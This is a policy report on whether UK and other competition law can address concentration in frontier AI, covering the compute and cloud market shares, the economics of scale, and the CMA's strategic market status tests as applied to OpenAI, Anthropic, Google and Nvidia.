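# Using competition law to limit concentration in frontier AI

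## What is concentrated in frontier AI, and why does it matter?

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, is the set of rules governments use to stop companies from fixing prices together, abusing a powerful position or buying up their rivals. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A handful of companies train these models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known), and a handful, including some of the same ones, control the chips and data centres needed for training. Since about 2023, competition authorities have worried that too few companies control too much of the industry. These authorities include the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in Britain, the European Commission in the EU, and the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which share the work in the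 United States.

How concentrated frontier AI looks depends a good deal on which part of it one counts.

### From chips to customers

AI chips carry out the enormous number of calculations needed to train a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power and that Google's and Amazon's own designs provide much of the rest. Nvidia designs its chips and pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) points out that chip design and manufacture as a whole are highly concentrated, with several bottlenecks.

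Compute means chips, data centres and cloud capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three quarters of that to chips Google designed itself. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of AI compute.

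Most companies that need compute rent it from a cloud provider. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), using figures from Synergy Research Group, reports that Amazon took 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share fell only from 62% to 61% in a year, although Amazon lost three points and Google gained three. These figures are only a rough guide to who rents out AI chips, because they cover every kind of cloud infrastructure, including a lot of storage and databases unrelated to AI.

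Two of the leading frontier developers rent their compute. OpenAI gets it mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use their parent companies' chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares developers by converting their compute into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceX's AI division. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, with OpenAI at 10% to 15%. Some AI compute has other uses, such as choosing which adverts and posts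 Google and Meta show people.

Nobody publishes comparable shares for data. Much of the training text comes from the public web, which any developer can collect subject to copyright and to what websites allow. Developers can't collect private data this way, and Vipra and Korinek argue that the large technology companies control the vast majority of data that people generate online, including searches, emails, videos and documents. Developers without such data buy licences, as OpenAI did from the publisher Axel Springer, or generate synthetic data with other models. Generating data takes computing power, so a developer that makes up for a data shortage this way needs more compute.

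Finally, the model has to reach people. Developers sell access through their own apps and interfaces for programmers, and cloud providers resell models in marketplaces such as Amazon's Bedrock. Microsoft and Google also put models into software that hundreds of millions of people already use. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024) identifies this route to market as a source of influence over which models people end up using. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers learned in training so that anyone can run them, spread largely through the hosting site Hugging Face. Nvidia has a deal to buy that site for $12.93 billion, according to Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026).

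Google is active in all of these layers. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi describe a competitive supply chain as one with several rivals in each layer and no company in more than one layer. Frontier AI falls far short of that standard, but the standard is harsh, because a company that designs its own chips and trains its own models can save money by fitting each to the other, and may pass some of the savings on to customers. Integration does harm when a company uses its control over one layer to keep rivals out of another.

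### Why costs favour a few large developers

Vipra and Korinek give a reason to expect concentration at the frontier even if every company competes fairly. A developer must spend heavily on compute, data, researchers and energy to train a model before it has any customers, but serving each additional user then costs very little. If F is the fixed cost, c the running cost per user and q the number of users, the average cost per user is F/q + c, which falls as q grows. A newcomer with few users has a higher average cost because it must spread the same F over fewer people.

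OpenAI's budget gives realistic figures for an example. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that in 2025 it used about half its compute for research and training and half to serve users. It had around a billion users. If we assume that spending was split the same way as compute, and round down, F is $8 billion a year and c is $8 per user.

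| Users | Research and training, per user | Running cost, per user | Average cost, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $800 | $8 | $808 |
| 100 million | $80 | $8 | $88 |
| 500 million | $16 | $8 | $24 |
| 1 billion | $8 | $8 | $16 |
| 2 billion | $4 | $8 | $12 |

A developer with 100 million users has to earn $88 from each to cover its costs, while one with a billion users has to earn only $16. Splitting the market also raises the total cost to society, because each company trains its own model. One company serving a billion people spends $16 billion, while two serving half a billion each spend $24 billion between them. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when a single firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek accept in a footnote that a single producer would be efficient on production costs alone. But it would also have a great deal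 of power over everybody else, so they want regulators to treat the leading developers somewhat like public utilities while competition authorities keep the market open to challengers.

Vipra and Korinek describe several other barriers. One general model can write travel itineraries and debug software, so its developer can enter many lines of business cheaply. Skilled researchers are scarce, and developers have become secretive about their methods. A Google engineer took the opposite view in a memo leaked in May 2023, arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection from open models, partly because small models trained on the outputs of large ones could come close to matching them. Vipra and Korinek respond by citing later research, in which such imitations did well on general enquiries but lacked the breadth and depth of the originals.

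The table also shows a weakness in the theory, because the savings from scale shrink as a developer grows. Growing from 100 million users to a billion saves $72 per user, but growing from one billion to two saves only $4. Half of the compute in the example goes on serving users, and scale does not remove that cost. In a large enough market, several developers can therefore have average costs too close together for the biggest to drive the others out by undercutting them. However, F is partly a choice. If the leader triples its spending on research and training to $24 billion and a small rival must match it to stay at the frontier, the rival's average cost rises to $248 against the leader's $32. Escalating spending on research and training can therefore reduce the number of developers in a way that running costs alone would not.

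Since 2023, the frontier AI market has looked more like a tight oligopoly than a monopoly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three leaders that Vipra and Korinek named, all still sell models near the frontier, and the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail by some months. Microsoft had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud services in 2023, but OpenAI now rents from at least three companies. SpaceX, which entered the market by buying the developer xAI, trains models and also rents out chips to customers including Anthropic and Google. SpaceX and Anthropic first appeared in Synergy's ranking of the ten largest cloud providers in 2026, with only 3% and 2% of the market respectively.

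None of this refutes Vipra and Korinek, whose forecast of "a single, or a small number of" leading producers, with fierce competition behind them, is broad enough to fit most outcomes. There is little support so far for the stronger claim that costs will leave only one firm at the frontier. However, investors and profitable parent companies are paying for much of the present rivalry, and they may not do so indefinitely. Haranas quotes Synergy's chief analyst, who expects many of the new cloud companies to struggle for profit and some to merge. Vipra and Korinek add that models that improve themselves could also change the market. Progress would then be fast and sustained, and only companies able to make still larger upfront investments would gain a lasting lead.

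If the field did shrink to one or two companies, the harm would go beyond high prices. A company whose customers cannot leave has little reason to improve privacy or reliability. Thousands of businesses built on one model would share its errors and security holes, and its owner could ruin any of them by withdrawing access. Vipra and Korinek also expect inequality to grow and companies to gain influence over their regulators, though they note that concentration could help safety as well as hurt it.

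### How competition law describes the problem

Competition authorities act against market power, not concentration alone. Market power is the ability to raise prices, worsen quality or exclude rivals without losing so many customers that doing so isn't worthwhile. To assess it, authorities usually start by defining the market, which is the set of products that customers treat as real substitutes. The standard test is whether a single company that controlled all the products in a group could profitably raise the price by 5% or 10%. If too many customers would switch to something outside the group, the group is too narrow and the authority widens it.

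Whether frontier models form their own market may depend on the task. If their price rose, a firm that uses AI to summarise emails might well switch to an open-weight model that is a few months behind, while a firm that uses it for difficult software engineering might pay the higher price. So there could be one market for ordinary work, with dozens of sellers, and a much narrower one for the hardest tasks. Many people use chatbots for free, which makes it awkward to test how they would respond to a price rise. An authority would instead have to ask whether a small drop in quality would make them switch. The best models also change every few months, so a market definition based on today's may be out of date before a case ends.

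How concentrated cloud computing appears depends on how the market is defined. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share, so a pure monopoly scores 10,000. The American merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud infrastructure scored roughly 1,350 in the third quarter of 2026, which makes it only moderately concentrated. A narrower market, such as very large clusters of the newest AI chips, could easily score far higher, but the public figures aren't good enough to calculate its score.

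Dominance is the legal term for market power above a certain level. EU courts define it as economic strength that lets a firm behave to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. They normally presume dominance when a firm holds a stable market share of 50% or more. UK law follows the same approach, while US law uses the term "monopoly power" and usually requires a higher share. Amazon's 26% share of cloud spending is well below the 50% threshold. Nvidia's share of AI computing power would exceed it if AI chips count as a separate market. It is legal for a firm to be dominant, but illegal for it to abuse that position.

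The most important abuse in a layered supply chain is foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out, fully or in part, by denying or worsening their access to inputs or customers. The simplest form is outright refusal. Gail Slater, a former head of the antitrust division at the US Department of Justice whom Bologa quotes, worries about subtler forms, in which a dominant cloud provider favours its own AI products through lower prices, earlier access to compute, bundling or technical integration. Authorities ask whether the company has both the ability and the incentive to foreclose. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic but also earns money by renting chips to it. Cutting Anthropic off would remove a rival but also lose Google a large customer, so Google could have an incentive to do it or to keep supplying Anthropic.

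The CMA's two reviews of foundation models, the large adaptable models that frontier developers build, centred on foreclosure. The CMA was fairly relaxed in the first review, which it opened in May 2023. Its September report noted significant competition and innovation at the time, according to *AI Foundation Models*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. The CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* set out seven non-binding principles for the industry: accountability, access to key inputs, diversity of business models, choice, flexibility to switch, fair dealing and transparency.

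In April 2024 the chief executive of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said of its work on AI, "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns." The CMA had counted over 90 partnerships involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia, and it described three risks. Companies that control compute, data or expertise might restrict access to them. Companies with strong positions in phones, search or office software might steer users towards their own models or their partners'. And the partnerships might extend existing market power along the supply chain. The CMA also warned that some markets could tip towards one or a few providers if data brought large returns to scale or if products improved as more people used them. It presented these as risks and did not find that any company had broken the law. It acknowledged that some of the partnerships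 might be essential to independent developers.

How quickly an authority can respond to such risks depends on the kind of rule it has. Under the traditional prohibition on abuse, it acts after the conduct has occurred. It has to define the market, prove dominance and abuse, and hear the company's justification, all before any appeals. Stucke and Ezrachi think this is too slow. They argue that authorities underestimated the forces that made today's technology giants so strong, and that cases that take years to build and litigate will not restore competition once a market has tipped.

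The alternative is to designate powerful firms in advance and impose duties on them before anyone has proved an abuse. The EU does this with "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, and the UK with firms that have "strategic market status". (Merger control also works in advance, but it covers one deal at a time.) But a rule written early, for a market that looks settled, may fit badly two years later, and spending on cloud infrastructure has doubled in eight quarters. Stucke and Ezrachi themselves observe that the big technology companies remain entrenched despite Europe's new rules, which suggests that acting early doesn't guarantee results.

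### When market power and dangerous capability come apart

People who worry about concentration in AI often fear that a few actors will control capabilities that could cause severe harm or prevent it, which is a different concern from high prices. This report calls this safety-relevant concentration. It often overlaps with market power, but either can exist without the other.

Frontier AI can be dangerous even in a market with plenty of competitors. Suppose twelve companies each sell a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Prices are close to cost, customers switch whenever a better model appears, and each seller has less than a tenth of the market. A competition authority would have no reason to intervene, but an attacker needs only one of the twelve to have poor safeguards. A thirteenth seller would make the market slightly more competitive and give the attacker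 another model to try, though it would also give defenders another tool for finding the flaws first.

A developer could have a few hundred customers for a mediocre product while running a model in its own data centre that is far stronger than anything on sale, and using that model only for its own research. Its market share would be close to zero. It would have no customers to overcharge for the strong model, and no rival would depend on access to it. An authority would struggle to define a market, since nobody buys the model. Yet the company would decide what the most powerful AI in the world works on and who learns that it exists. A company can have much capital and few customers. Stucke and Ezrachi mention Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that investors valued at over $5 billion in its first months, before it had anything to sell.

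Competition law would be of limited use against the secretive developer. An authority might be able to review the deal if a larger company tried to buy it. If the developer used its model to take over another industry, an authority could measure its market power there, but that power could come years after the capability. In the meantime, ordinary remedies might help the developer. It would probably rent its chips from one of the large cloud providers, so an order that made those providers offer compute on better terms would lower its costs too.

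## Could a frontier AI developer be given strategic market status in the UK?

Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to designate a powerful technology company as having strategic market status (SMS) and then set rules for it. It has designated Google and Apple, and has proposed to designate Microsoft, for established products such as search, phone software and office software. It has never designated a company for selling access to frontier models.

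### What the CMA has to show

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA designates a company for a particular "digital activity", not for its business as a whole. Google can therefore have SMS in search without having it in cloud computing. Digital activities include providing services over the internet and providing digital content such as software, even if nobody pays for it. They also include "any other activity carried out for the purposes of" either. The CMA may treat several of a company's digital activities as one if they have similar purposes or work in combination for a specific purpose. It reads this power broadly, and under its *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance* it could group products that customers usually buy together or products in the same supply chain.

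The activity must also be linked to the UK. It is linked if it has a significant number of UK users, if the company carries on business in the UK, or if the activity is likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on UK trade. The company and the rest of its corporate group must together have a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK over twelve months. Turnover includes non-digital sales, and the CMA uses the higher of the last two years' figures.

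Many large companies pass those tests. The CMA must then find that the company has both "substantial and entrenched market power" and "a position of strategic significance" in the activity. A position is strategically significant if at least one of four conditions is met: the company has great size or scale in the activity, many other businesses use the activity in their own work, the company can extend its market power into a range of other activities, or it can determine or strongly influence how other businesses behave. None of these conditions concerns national security or dangerous capabilities. A company with hundreds of millions of users can meet them fairly easily.

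Market power is the harder condition. In its guidance, the CMA treats market power as substantial when a company does not face strong competition in the activity. Signs of this include large advantages over smaller rivals, high barriers to entry, customers who have no good alternative or struggle to switch, and profits well above normal over a long period, though none is essential. The CMA does not have to define a market first, so it avoids the difficult questions about substitutes that an ordinary dominance case would raise for AI. To decide whether the power is entrenched, it must look at least five years ahead and consider what would happen without a designation.

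The CMA can open an investigation once it has reasonable grounds to think it may be able to designate a company. It then has nine months to consult the public and decide, though the Act allows extensions in some circumstances. If the CMA misses the deadline, the law treats it as having decided against designation. A designation lasts five years, and the CMA must start reviewing it at least nine months before it ends. It can also start a review sooner and revoke the designation early. The CMA sets the rules a designated company must follow, called conduct requirements, in a separate step.

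### How the CMA has treated AI so far

The CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search on 10 October 2025, after finding that more than 90% of UK searches were made on Google. The designation covers AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary results, and AI Mode, which lets people search through conversation. It excludes the Gemini assistant, Google's rival to ChatGPT, although the CMA said it would keep that under review. All three use Google's Gemini models, so the designation covers some products built on those models but not others.

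The CMA made further designations on 22 October 2025, covering Apple's and Google's mobile platforms. Google's designation includes its operating system, app distribution, browsers and browser engines (AiSeek, *CMA designates Google's mobile platform with strategic market status*, 2026). The CMA considered whether AI could disrupt these platforms. If people started asking an assistant to book a taxi instead of opening an app, for example, Apple and Google might lose some of their control over phones. The CMA concluded that AI was unlikely to end either company's market power over the next five years, and it did not treat the possibility of disruption as a reason to hold back from designating them.

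By September 2026 the CMA was taking AI assistants more seriously as alternatives to search. It revised its plan for choice screens, the menus on which Android and Chrome users would pick a search provider. Telecompaper's *UK wants Google to add AI assistants to Android* reports that the CMA wanted the screens to include assistants because people increasingly use ChatGPT and Perplexity instead of search engines. Google is contesting the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026), while OpenAI wants more assistants to be eligible.

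The Microsoft case comes closest to AI in the workplace. The CMA opened it on 14 May 2026 (CMA, *Microsoft's business software ecosystem*, 2026). On 16 October it proposed to designate the company, and the deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). The proposal covers PC operating systems, office suites, security software, server operating systems and relational databases (programs that store information in linked tables) (Woollacott, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, 2026). The CMA says more than one million UK businesses and public bodies use these products (Salvador, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*, 2026).

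The proposal shows that the CMA thinks it can group products as different as a spreadsheet and a server operating system into a single activity. Part of its reasoning is that Microsoft's commercial practices and the way its products fit together make it hard for customers to leave. Woollacott reports that the CMA also plans to investigate whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools, and whether other AI providers can compete on equal terms with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. A final designation could therefore matter a lot to AI companies that sell to offices, even though the case is about older software.

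When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) responded with consumer protection law. It said that companies must describe such products clearly and offer fair terms, and that it expected similar products in the coming months. Consumer law applies to sellers of any size, so the CMA did not need to show that Meta had market power in agents.

### OpenAI and Anthropic: access to models

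Selling access to models is a digital activity on any reading of the definition. A chatbot is a service provided over the internet, whether or not the user pays, and so is the interface through which programmers send requests to a model. Published model weights are digital content. Training counts too, because a developer trains a model in order to provide it. A model that a developer kept only for its own research would fit the definition less easily, since nobody outside the company would receive a service or any content. Both companies have many British customers, so the link to the UK is easy to establish.

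Anthropic's turnover is close to the global threshold. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* gives $65 billion as £48 billion, which implies an exchange rate of about $1.35 to the pound and a threshold of about $34 billion. Anthropic's turnover was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, which cites the company's filing for its stock market listing. That makes $33.2 billion, or £24.5 billion, in nine months. Adding the last quarter of 2025 should take the total just over the threshold, though a rise of a few percent in the pound could push it back under.

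By the end of 2026, Anthropic's turnover should clearly be high enough. Sacra estimates that its sales were running at $80 billion a year in October. If it takes $20 billion in the last quarter, its revenue for 2026 will be about $53 billion, or £39 billion. The CMA normally starts from a company's latest published annual accounts, which would be misleading here because Anthropic's revenue in 2025 must have been below $9 billion. But the CMA allows itself to use another figure when there have been significant changes since a company prepared its accounts.

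OpenAI's revenue probably falls short for now. It rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which implies just under $7 billion in the second. Even if the two quarters before that each matched the second, revenue for the year to September would be about $31 billion, or £23 billion. At the end of November, sales were running at about $50 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If OpenAI merely holds that pace, its revenue for the year to March 2027 will be about $42 billion, or £31 billion.

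Either company could also qualify on UK turnover alone. The £1 billion threshold is 4% to 5% of each company's recent annual revenue, and the UK could plausibly account for that share because it is rich and keen on AI.

The real obstacle is proving market power. Profits that stay well above normal are one of the CMA's simplest pieces of evidence for it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has them. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". Anthropic made $974 million in the second quarter but had an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). These losses do not rule out market power, since a company may lose money for years to build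 a position that rivals can't attack.

Market shares do not help much either. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of American internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude, Anthropic's assistant. These are not market shares, because one person can use all three, and British figures may differ. ChatGPT leads, but Gemini, with three quarters as many users, is not a weak rival. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, however, was 70% higher than OpenAI's, and most of its growth comes from businesses. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's growth, though faster than OpenAI's, has begun to slow.

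A company can be designated even if it has strong rivals. The CMA found that Apple and Google each have substantial power in mobile platforms, despite both being enormous. According to its guidance, a competitor of similar size may still exert too little pressure. People seldom switch between iPhones and Android phones, but a programmer can often send the same request to a different company's model by changing a few lines of code, and cloud marketplaces sell several developers' models side by side. As long as customers can switch this easily, it's difficult to see how the CMA could find that OpenAI or Anthropic individually has substantial power in model access. The law doesn't allow it to designate three companies together for their collective power.

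If the CMA did find substantial power in one of them, it could still find that power entrenched even though the best model changes every few months. Under its guidance, the CMA does not need to predict how the industry will develop, and recently gained power can be entrenched if its sources are likely to last. Where the CMA finds substantial power and no "clear and convincing evidence" that something will dissipate it, it will generally lean towards finding that the power is entrenched.

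The CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include several of the largest technology companies, objects to that approach. It argues that the CMA comes close to assuming that substantial power is entrenched, although Parliament made the two separate requirements. The CCIA points out that power can be substantial today but still fragile if well-resourced companies in neighbouring markets could enter. That is a fair description of AI, where Amazon and Meta both came from other businesses and now train large models of their own.

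Whether the objection succeeds depends on where the developer's power comes from. Having the best model is a poor basis for a finding of entrenchment, since a rival may release a better one within months. Other advantages could last much longer. Anthropic has committed to buying $895.4 billion of compute, according to Rijo, which is about eleven years of its revenue at October's pace. Few newcomers could sign contracts on that scale. Personal agents may matter more. Someone who has spent two years teaching an assistant their preferences, and has connected it to their email, calendar and bank, has a good reason to stay when a competitor releases a slightly better model. If assistants develop this way, OpenAI's large consumer audience could give it entrenched power even if its models lose their lead, though the CMA would need evidence that users actually stay.

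### Google: AI assistants

Google easily passes the first three tests. Its assistant is an internet service with many UK users, its group turnover is many times the threshold, and its scale alone makes its position strategically significant.

The CMA would still have to show that Google has substantial market power in assistants, where it appears to be second to OpenAI. Google's power in search and on Android phones lets it put Gemini in front of people who were not looking for an assistant, and its own chips and data centres let it bear the cost of serving them. These advantages could help the CMA show that rivals will struggle to grow, but they do not amount to power in assistants while ChatGPT has more users. The law requires power in the activity itself, and being able to extend power from elsewhere only helps to establish strategic significance.

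If Gemini overtakes ChatGPT, the CMA could review Google's existing search designation and add the Gemini assistant to it. The Act lets the CMA reopen a designation at any time and use the same investigation to consider a "similar or connected" activity. The review would have the same nine-month limit as a new case, but the CMA would start with years of evidence about Google. The Act also lets the CMA revise its description of a designated activity, provided the activity stays substantially the same. If search and the assistant merged into one product, as AI Mode suggests they might, the CMA might be able to include Gemini without a new finding of market power.

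Google can argue that the better assistants become as substitutes for search, the weaker the case that its power in search is entrenched. The CMA has given this argument some support by asking for ChatGPT to appear on a choice screen for search providers. The CMA can answer, as it did in the mobile cases, that an emerging rival is not yet a strong one. But it must begin its next review of the search designation by January 2030, and it will then have to reconcile these two positions using the evidence available at the time.

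### Nvidia: chips and software

Nvidia looks like the strongest candidate on market power. Epoch AI estimates that its chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, a much higher share than any developer has in models. Nvidia has also kept more than 70% of its revenue after production costs for several years, while OpenAI and Anthropic lack such lasting profits. Customers find it hard to leave because many have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. However, Google and Amazon have their own chips that do the same work.

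It is unclear whether selling a chip is a digital activity. A chip is a physical object, so selling one does not itself provide a service over the internet or digital content. It can qualify only as an activity "carried out for the purposes of" providing one of those. On a broad reading, it does qualify, because cloud providers buy AI chips to provide services over the internet. But the same reasoning would also cover selling cooling equipment for a data centre, and perhaps concrete. On a narrow reading, the purposes must be the seller's, so Nvidia's chip sales would count only to the extent that they support Nvidia's own digital services or software. The Act's wording does not settle which reading is correct, so a court might have to decide.

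CUDA gives the CMA a better starting point, because software is digital content even when the company gives it away. Customers always use CUDA with Nvidia's chips. The CMA could describe the two as a single activity because customers buy them in combination, but the Act allows this only if each is a digital activity in its own right. For chip sales to qualify, the CMA would have to argue that Nvidia sells chips at least partly for the purposes of providing its software, when most people would say it provides the software to sell chips.

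Before the regime began, the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The UK's new digital markets regime* (2024) warned that grouping without clear limits could become a "backdoor" through which the CMA designates activities where a company has no substantial and entrenched power. Nvidia would be an unusual case, because its power in chips is easier to show than its power in software alone. The CMA could avoid this objection by designating Nvidia only for CUDA. That might help competitors whose chips cannot run programs written for CUDA, but it would probably leave the price and supply of Nvidia's own chips outside the regime.

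The requirement for a UK link should be easier to meet. Nvidia does business in Britain, and the CMA says in its guidance that even a foreign company with no direct UK sales may qualify if it supplies a key component of something that people ultimately buy in the UK. The CMA's example is software, but the guidance still shows that the CMA expects the regime to reach some suppliers the public never deals with.

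### Should the CMA act early?

The main argument for early designation is that the process is slow. The CMA opened its investigation into Google's search business in January 2025, and twenty months later it was still revising its plan for choice screens. A similar case against an AI company might not produce its first rules until several generations of models had been released and replaced. If customers settled on one assistant in the meantime, the CMA would be trying to restore competition that it could have protected, which is the failure Stucke and Ezrachi fear. The CMA can also revoke a mistaken designation, which is easier than restoring lost competition.

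The CMA has no clear legal basis for designating a company that lacks substantial market power today but seems likely to gain it in three years. It starts with the power a company has at the time of the investigation and uses the five-year forecast to test whether that power will last. It can still designate a company whose existing power might fade. OpenAI and Anthropic lack substantial market power today, and it is unclear whether they are heading for it.

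Another reason to wait is that OpenAI is probably the most serious challenger Google has faced in search for two decades. Rules that take up OpenAI's managers' time, or make it launch features later in Britain, could protect Google, which the CMA has already found to be too powerful. Meanwhile, the CMA could collect the evidence it would need, such as how often UK users switch assistants and what they lose when they do. The Act also lets the CMA investigate a company again after deciding against designation.

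The CMA's choices are also political. In January 2025 the government removed its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair. Ministers had been telling regulators to do more for economic growth, and in May 2025 they issued a formal steer asking the CMA to put growth and investment at the centre of its work. American pressure also discourages intervention. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminate against American technology companies. Google, Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are all American.

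Despite this pressure, the CMA designated Google and Apple nine months after Bokkerink's removal and made its proposal on Microsoft a year later. The pressure may have more effect on whether the CMA opens cases at all. It has no duty to open an investigation, or to designate a company that meets every condition, and it has so far chosen not to open SMS cases on cloud computing. Ministers can also intervene more directly by changing the turnover thresholds, with Parliament's approval. If they doubled the global threshold to £50 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic would both fall below it today and could meet the turnover condition only through their UK sales.

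The government has also signed cooperation agreements with both companies, partly in the hope of investment and better public services. The CMA would therefore be investigating companies that ministers are trying to attract, and on present evidence it would probably not find enough market power to act.

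## What could UK conduct requirements make an AI company do?

If the CMA designated a frontier developer, the company would have to report some of its acquisitions, but little else would change straight away. In its *Introduction to the consultation* on Google's search engine, the CMA pointed out that designation does not imply wrongdoing and that the Act does not require it to impose any particular rules. The CMA writes the rules for each company separately, within limits that Parliament set.

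### The powers that follow designation

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, every conduct requirement must serve at least one of three objectives. Fair dealing means treating users fairly and dealing with them on reasonable terms. Open choices means that users can choose freely and easily between the company's services and those of other companies. Trust and transparency means that users have the information they need to understand a service and to decide whether and how to use it. Users include potential users and businesses. For example, the CMA has treated website publishers as users of Google's search engine.

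Each requirement must also belong to one of 13 permitted types. Five are duties. The CMA can make a company trade on fair and reasonable terms, handle complaints effectively, give clear information about the activity, explain important changes in advance, and present options and default settings in a way that helps users choose well. The other eight are prohibitions. The CMA can stop a company from discriminating between users, favouring its own products, tying one product to another, restricting interoperability (the ability of one firm's product to work with another's), restricting how people use the service, using data unfairly, or making it harder to use other companies' products. It can also stop a company from using its other activities to strengthen its position in the designated one.

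The CMA must also judge the rule to be proportionate, take account of the likely benefits to consumers and consult the public. If it later suspects a breach, it has six months to investigate. A company can defend itself with the "countervailing benefits exemption", which has five conditions. The conduct must benefit users, the benefits must outweigh the harm to competition, the benefits must be unobtainable without the conduct, the conduct must be proportionate, and effective competition must remain. If the company persuades the CMA that it meets all five, the CMA must close the case.

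Otherwise the CMA can order the company to stop and to repair the damage. It can also fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, plus up to 5% of daily turnover for each day the company ignores an order. For a company with Anthropic's likely 2026 revenue of £39 billion, the maximum would be £3.9 billion, plus about £5 million a day.

The CMA can settle some disputes over payment through the final offer mechanism. It asks each side what payment terms it considers fair, then imposes one side's terms. It can't impose a compromise. Suppose a developer asks £10 for a certain amount of use of its model, a customer offers £2, and the CMA thinks £5 would be fair. If the CMA picks the offer closer to its own view, the customer wins, but the developer would have won by asking for £7. Both sides therefore have a reason to be moderate. The CMA can use the mechanism only if the company has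 already broken an order to trade on fair terms and there is no other satisfactory way to fix the problem in a reasonable time. The original investigation can take six months and the final offer another six, by which time the model in dispute may be obsolete.

Pro-competition interventions are a broader power than conduct requirements. The CMA must first investigate, for up to nine months, and find that something about the designated activity is harming competition. It can then order almost any proportionate remedy that it could impose after a traditional market investigation, including a break-up. The order isn't limited to the 13 permitted types of conduct requirement, and it can cover conduct outside the designated activity. The CMA can also test a remedy on some of the company's users before settling on it, or recommend action to other public bodies.

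### Publishers' content in Google's AI answers

The CMA proposed its first four conduct requirements on 28 January 2026, all for Google's search engine. They covered publishers' control over how AI uses their content, fair ranking, data portability and choice screens. Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) supports the three statutory objectives but argues that some of the proposals would be disproportionate and would harm users, publishers and Google's ability to invest in the UK.

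The CMA imposed the publisher requirement on 3 June. Google uses the web pages it collects for its search engine in its AI as well, and the CMA found that publishers had too little choice over this. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from both training and "grounding", which means looking up pages to help compose an answer. Google must not lower publishers in the ordinary search results for opting out. It must also credit publishers clearly in AI answers and tell them how people engage with their content there.

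These controls apply to the Gemini assistant and to the models that Google sells to programmers, although the designation behind them covers only general search. They extend to these products because Google's search crawler collected the content. The CMA can therefore use a designation in an older market to gain some control over a frontier developer's training data without finding market power in AI.

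The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) records Google's objection that letting publishers opt out page by page would require constant re-crawling and give users an inconsistent service. The CMA saw no evidence that extra crawling was necessary, and Google later accepted that page-level controls were feasible if it had nine months to build them. Google also warned that a control over fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, could worsen its search rankings. The CMA included fine-tuning anyway, but did not make Google remove content its models had already learned from.

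Google had more success on two other points. It argued that publishers would be free-riding if they could keep appearing in its AI products outside search while withholding their pages from training, and the CMA decided against separate controls for the two uses. Google also feared that it would have to reveal how its AI works, so the CMA allowed it to leave out commercial information if disclosure might significantly harm its legitimate business interests. Google's complaint that it might face heavier restrictions than its AI rivals failed, because the regime is designed to set rules for individual powerful companies.

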